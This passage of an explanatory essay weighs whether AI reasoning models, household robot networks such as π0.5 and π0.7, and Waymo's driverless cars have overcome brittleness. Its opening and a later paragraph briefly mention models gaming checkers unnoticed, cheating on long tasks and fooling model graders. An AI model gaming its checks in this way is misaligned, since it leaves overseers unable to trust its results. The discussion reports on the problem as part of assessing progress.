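A critic can accept every gain above and still see the old pattern of brittleness. Models failed on problems with disguised names, then on games, and in each case they improved after the failure had become a public target. Weaknesses then appeared elsewhere, in the harness or in unusual combinations of rules. Reinforcement learning has also introduced a kind of failure that speech transcription errors did not involve. A model that learns to satisfy a checker may do so in ways nobody intended, and outside a test there may be no one watching for this.

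The main evidence for the opposing view comes from planning. Disguised names used to make models fail completely. They now lower the best model's performance by 6%, on new problems far larger than the old ones, and nobody wrote rules for the new names. Object recognition went through a similar change between the first ImageNet networks and CLIP. The ARC-AGI-3 results also support this view, since the games give no instructions that a model could match against its training data.

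For planning with complete rules, the second case is stronger because the old failure has nearly gone, a conventional planner provides a fair baseline, and the researchers wrote new problems. Arithmetic with irrelevant details can't be judged until someone reruns the test on current models. For long, open-ended work, the critics have the stronger case so far, because the measured gap between what a model can do occasionally and what it can do reliably is wide, and cheating makes even that measurement doubtful.

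### Reasoning that no program can check

All of these tests have a definite end that a program can detect. ARC-AGI-3 hides the goal from the player, but the game registers when a level is complete, and ARC Prize notes that the benchmark's games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals. A legal strategy or a plan for reorganising a hospital either has no such signal or produces one only years later.

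Early evidence on whether the gains spread to other tasks was discouraging. When OpenAI introduced o1-preview in 2024, human raters clearly preferred it to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some kinds of writing. Better habits, such as checking a step or considering an alternative, could still carry over to other work. Developers also use language models to grade answers that no simple program can check, but these graders can be fooled, as the automatic quality scores for translation were.

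A test in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's would be more informative than another puzzle. OpenAI's GDPval is such a test and covers tasks from dozens of occupations. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra.

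## Whether robotics and driving are following the same course

A robot with a correct plan can still fail if its gripper closes two centimetres from the cup. Factory robots usually avoid this by repeating programmed movements on parts that always arrive in the same position. The old brittleness in robotics is that such a robot can miss a part that is slightly out of place. Most commercial robots still work in tightly controlled places, according to *π0.5* (2025), a post from Physical Intelligence, a US start-up that trains general-purpose robot networks.

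Robotics lacks several properties that the five successful domains shared. People post videos of themselves washing dishes, but they don't record their joint angles and grip forces, so the web has no large store of actions for robots to copy. A robot's actions also change what it sees next, and a rare failure can injure someone. Driving shares the last two problems but has more data, since a car can record its driver's steering and braking on every trip.

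### How small errors grow during a task

A robot that chooses a movement every second makes 900 movements in a 15-minute cleaning job. If it gets 99.9% of them right and a single bad movement ruins the job, it succeeds about 41% of the time (0.999⁹⁰⁰). If it can repair nine out of ten bad movements, it succeeds about 91% of the time.

Repair is difficult for a network that learned by copying people, because people rarely get into the situations its mistakes create. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell showed that the cost of a copying network's errors can grow with the square of the task's length:

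extra cost ≤ ε · T²

Here ε is the error rate per step in familiar situations and T is the number of steps. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance at each step of making a mistake that puts it in an unfamiliar situation, and gets every step wrong from then on. It makes about 5 wrong steps on average in a task of 100 steps, and about 19 in a task of 200. A robot that recovered immediately would average 0.1 wrong steps in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

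Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau trained a small network to steer a van. His human examples showed the van in the middle of the road, so the network had no example of returning there after drifting. He added shifted versions of the camera images, paired with the steering that would correct the drift. Folding laundry tolerates less error than driving does. A company working with Physical Intelligence points out that a slightly misplaced corner can affect the final fold.

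### From web pictures to robot movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and returns movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one that controls two-armed robots on wheels. It works as follows:

1. Training starts from a vision-language model that has already learned from images and text on the web.
2. The developers add robot demonstrations, which pair camera images and joint positions with the movements that followed. They code the movements as symbols, so the network can learn to predict them as it predicts text.
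3. They mix in other material, such as questions about pictures and recordings of other kinds of robot. Only 2.4% of the examples in this first stage show wheeled robots doing housework, from about 400 hours of recordings in about 100 homes.
4. A second stage adds a smaller network called an action expert. It starts from random numbers and turns them into a smooth movement in ten steps.
5. In use, the model first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate". The action expert then produces 50 commands, enough for one second.

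The last step splits one probability into two:

π(a, s | o, g) = π(a | o, s) · π(s | o, g)

where g is the overall instruction, o is what the robot observes, s is the subtask and a is the movement. The movement depends on the subtask but not directly on the instruction, so the model can learn what to do next from web data and spoken coaching, and how to move from any robot with similar arms. The company's later model, π0.7, pairs a language model of 4 billion parameters with an action expert of 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

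### Unseen homes and objects

Black and colleagues tested π0.5, a robot control model, in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in sinks, clothes in laundry baskets and items in drawers. Most tasks took two to five minutes. The scores measure progress through a task, so a robot that moves half the dishes gets about 50%.

They also trained versions of the model on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version saw the same number of different examples, so the number of locations varied but the amount of data did not. Average performance in unseen mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations performed about as well as a model trained on data from the test homes.

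This is stronger evidence for coverage than most studies of CLIP, where the source of the data changed along with its variety. But the 104 homes were enough only when combined with the other training data. Models trained only on the household recordings did much worse, even when those recordings came from the test homes.

Physical Intelligence measured how often the robot put the right object in a drawer or sink when parts of the training data were missing:

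| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| No data from fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The full model did better on unfamiliar kinds of object than on familiar ones, probably because the unfamiliar objects were easier to handle. Novelty may therefore still reduce performance, despite the 94% result. The differences within the last column are more informative. Web data helped the model name new things, and recordings from other robots helped with everything.

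Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that also learned from human videos and from robots' own attempts. Asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it partly completed the task after some false starts, and it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The developers had collected no demonstrations of the task, but a long search found two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer. The model also folded shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which there were no laundry recordings. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators using those arms for the task for the first time.

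The company reports that π0.7 succeeds more than 90% of the time on many familiar tasks and 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. The company ran all of these tests itself, on tasks it chose.

### Moving the camera and the objects

LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, reports that recent vision-language-action models score 97 to 98% on it. Two newer benchmarks, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, change the scenes. In LIBERO-PRO, OpenVLA and π0, which had both scored above 90%, fell to 0% when objects were moved slightly from their training positions. π0.5 still scored 38% on one group of tasks. In LIBERO-Plus, changing the camera angle or the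 robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. Many models also largely ignored the instruction.

A robot that fails because a bowl has moved has the same weakness as a programmed factory arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that scores above 90% on the original LIBERO benchmark largely reflect memorisation. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, tested this with a program that finds the most similar moments in the demonstrations and replays the movements that followed. It succeeded on 91.7% of LIBERO tasks without training a network to choose actions, and its success rate fell less on LIBERO-Plus than that of any VLA they tested.

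Newer models do better on the altered scenes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% across 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, with no extra training for the variants. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports another model's LIBERO-Plus scores by type of change: 98.3% under different lighting, 93.3% with different backgrounds, 69.7% with a moved camera, and 66.0% when the robot started in a different pose. That model expresses movements relative to the camera view instead of in fixed room coordinates, and the largest gains were on the camera and pose changes.

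General-purpose robot networks are also usually more sensitive to changes in viewpoint and starting position than to changes in light and background, as *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes. A likely reason is that pictures from the web teach a network what a bowl looks like in any light, but not how far to move an arm when the camera is ten centimetres further left.

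### Real robots outside the developer's laboratory

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, built a test that other laboratories can copy for about $1,050. They trained seven models on the same 500 demonstrations, 50 for each of ten tasks, and ran each model five times per task. The best model, π0.5, had a success rate of 54% on familiar versions of the tasks and 35% on altered ones.

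Huang and colleagues say that pretrained VLAs did about as well with new colours and shapes as with familiar ones. That holds for two of the models, but on the five tasks concerned π0.5 went from 17 successes in 25 attempts to 12, a drop that could be chance with so few attempts. The models did clearly worse at counting. When asked to shake a pepper pot twice after training on other numbers, they kept shaking and failed to put it down. π0.5 also failed on nearly half of the familiar versions, because it couldn't yet do the tasks reliably with a cheap arm and 50 examples, not because it was brittle to unusual conditions.

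*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) measured speed on a better arm. The best of four public vision-language-action models (VLAs) took about seven times as long per operation as a person controlling the same robot remotely. The hardware could evidently go faster, so the software was limiting the speed.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested π0.5 and four other models on tasks that need some everyday reasoning, without training them on those tasks. None succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task, and success rates fell below 20% when something hid or covered the target. Models with different designs failed in similar ways.

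This evidence suggests that brittleness has become less common in household robots but persists. People do far better on nearly all of these tasks, and the standard benchmark rewards models for replaying its own demonstrations. *RoboArena* (2025) partly addresses the problem of tuning models to a test. Its evaluators compare pairs of models on real robots in many places, so developers can't prepare for one fixed scene. New failures, such as a dropped plate, are easier to notice than a mistranslated sentence, but only after the damage is done.

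### Brooks on touch

Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), argues that robots can't repeat the success of speech, vision and language by watching people work. His argument runs as follows:

1. Learning in those three fields never started from raw signals. Speech systems use frequency bands that telephone engineers chose because they preserve what a listener needs. Image networks receive pixels in their original layout, and many apply the same filters everywhere, an idea taken from animal brains. Language models receive text already divided into pieces of words.
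2. Engineers could build these front ends because people had long been recording sound, pictures and writing for others to hear, see or read elsewhere.
3. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.
4. Dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure. In one experiment a woman picked up and lit a match in seven seconds, but took about four times as long after an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips.
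5. Video of hands therefore leaves out information that a robot needs, however much of it a company collects.

Brooks concludes that profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He has decades of experience in robotics and a commercial interest in the dispute, because he runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots.

The first step is weaker than it looks, because later image networks work well without built-in filters, and dividing text into pieces is a small amount of engineering compared with what the networks learn. The match experiment supports his claim that touch matters, although the woman did light the match. But she had learned the skill with normal fingertips and could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and a robot trained on video has neither advantage.

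He most directly attacks learning from human video. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models gain the ability to transfer skills from human videos to robots as they grow. Video can show which drawer to open and in what order to do things, so it may help a robot plan even if it can't teach it how to grip. Simulation can produce any amount of data on contact forces, but the data is only as accurate as the simulator's model of them. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation, with randomly varied physics, and the hand then turned a real Rubik's cube. When the cube was fully scrambled, it succeeded in only 20% of attempts.

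Large collections of remotely operated demonstrations have produced the strongest results so far, including the folded shirts. Brooks accepts that towels and T-shirts are within reach, because they need only a simple pinch and a precision of one to three centimetres. He thinks a better test is the "robot Olympics" proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson, which includes tasks such as cleaning peanut butter off a hand. Physical Intelligence says it solved a series of these tasks after fine-tuning, which is evidence against any claim that vision and joint positions are useless for delicate work. But Brooks's objection was to general-purpose humanoids, and training separately for each task doesn't show general dexterity. Both sides could also turn out to be right if better touch sensors let networks learn from the data he says are missing.

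### Driverless cars

Even Brooks writes that people now expect human-level city driving from robotaxis. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by the end of 2025 it was also carrying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

A modular driving system detects objects, predicts their movements and plans a path in separate stages. The planner might receive "cyclist, 12 metres ahead, moving at 15 km/h". Engineers can check that description, but it would leave out a glance over the shoulder that hints at a turn. An end-to-end network can use the glance but is harder to inspect. Tesla moved its driver-assistance software in this direction in 2024, using cameras without lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Waymo combines cameras, radar, lidar and detailed maps. The two companies' approaches differ less than they did, because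 Waymo's stages are largely learned. Waymo researchers built an experimental end-to-end model, EMMA, in 2024, but reported that it could process only a few image frames and couldn't use lidar.

Waymo and Tesla differ in sensors, maps and operating areas as well as in design, so Waymo's better safety record doesn't prove that modular design is better. Tesla's assistance system works on far more roads than Waymo's system, but it has mostly relied on a human driver to catch its mistakes.

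In 2025 Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Waymo staff took part in both studies, but insurance claims and crash reports are harder to skew in a company's favor than benchmark scores.

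Neither study can show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. About 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so human drivers would average less than one death over 56.7 million miles.

### When the same car makes the same mistake

A low average crash rate also hides the risk that cars in a fleet will make the same mistake, because they all run the same software. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Both cars had wrongly predicted how the truck would move. Two human drivers might also have hit it, but their mistakes would have been less closely related.

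The school district in Austin reported at least 19 cases in the autumn of 2025 in which Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus, some of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo recalled its software that December. School buses are common, so these errors are brittleness in the ordinary sense, even though the system performs very well on average.

Remote staff handle many of the cases that the software can't. According to Waymo, its remote staff answer a car's queries or suggest a path, but don't steer. This works as long as cars need help at different times. If 1,000 cars each need help once an hour and each answer takes a minute, about 17 staff can keep up. If something makes every car need help every five minutes, the company needs 200 staff.

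On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions without working lights, but some requested confirmation first, and the surge of requests caused delays. Cars stopped in the road, and Waymo suspended the service. Stopping is normally a car's safest response to uncertainty, and few other systems in these domains have as good a fallback, but it works badly when hundreds of cars stop at once.

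### Data, engineering and restricted areas

Waymo's success came from broad data, engineering and restricted service areas. Broad data made the cars good at recognising and predicting road users, and the move to new cities shows that this skill isn't tied to Phoenix. Engineers gave the cars overlapping sensors, so lidar can detect a pedestrian whom a camera misses in the dark. Waymo also avoided the hardest conditions by restricting where the cars drove. It mapped each city and tested there before opening the service, and none of its first five cities has long snowy winters.

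The restrictions matter most for judging the critics' claim, because they lower the crash rate partly by keeping the car close to its home conditions. Factory robots have always relied on the same approach. A fair test would measure how much preparation each new city needs and how often cars there request help, compared with the first city at the same stage. Crash rates alone aren't enough, because a company can keep them low by expanding slowly. Restricting the area is less useful for household robots, which are meant to work in homes that nobody has mapped.
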